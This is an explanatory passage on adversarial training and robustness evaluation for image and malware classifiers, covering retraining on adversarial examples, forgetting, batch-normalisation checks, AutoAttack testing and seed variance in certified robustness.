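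**Too many adversarial examples can make a network easier to fool.** In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks to detect malicious Android apps from a list of yes-or-no features. Their attack hides a malicious app by adding up to 20 harmless features. They then trained the networks for one more epoch on 20, 100 or 250 such apps, mixed with harmless ones. For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67% with 100 adversarial apps, but rose to as much as 79% with 250. For a network trained with 50% malware, the rate fell only with 250, from 69% to 68%.

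This is weak evidence about the best share, because the proportion of malware in the retraining batches stayed the same while the number of apps grew. The changes may also be partly chance. Elsewhere the paper gives a success rate of 63% for a network of the same design trained with 30% malware, ten points below the starting value here. If these figures come from two separately trained networks, the difference between them is larger than the effect of retraining. The study does show that one can't assume more adversarial examples are better. Grosse and colleagues also recommend repeating the process with new examples for each retrained network.

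**Forgetting** occurs when accuracy on the perturbed images rises but accuracy on ordinary validation images falls, often within the first epoch. Average accuracy can hide this, so it helps to count separately the validation images that fine-tuning corrected and those it made wrong. A run that corrects 130 images but makes 400 wrong has a forgetting problem, even if the network learned everything it was meant to.

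Fine-tuning for more epochs doesn't always restore the accuracy lost on clean images. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to resist several kinds of attack at once. A network that was already robust became steadily more accurate on clean images with more epochs, but an ordinary network lost a great deal of clean accuracy even after 15 epochs.

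Mismatched batch-normalisation statistics can lower accuracy in a way that looks like forgetting. One can check for this by recomputing the means and standard deviations on clean images without changing any weights. If accuracy recovers, the statistics caused the drop. If it doesn't, one can try a lower learning rate, a larger share of clean images, or interpolating between the old and new weights.

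If robustness is one of the aims, the test should use AutoAttack at a standard perturbation limit such as 8/255, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Accuracy should also fall steadily towards zero as the limit grows, since a large enough perturbation can turn any image into another. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing. It is also a warning sign if an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does.

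Testing at several perturbation limits can also show differences that testing at one limit can miss. Ngnawé and colleagues average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the chosen limit. One of their networks for recognising birds had a robust accuracy of 41.87% when fine-tuned with a fixed limit of 4/255, and 41.61% when the limit was raised gradually. The average over all sizes was 57.55% with the fixed limit and 63.82% with the gradual increase, because the gradual increase made the network much more accurate on clean and slightly perturbed images.

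Measuring robustness may take even more seeds than measuring accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.
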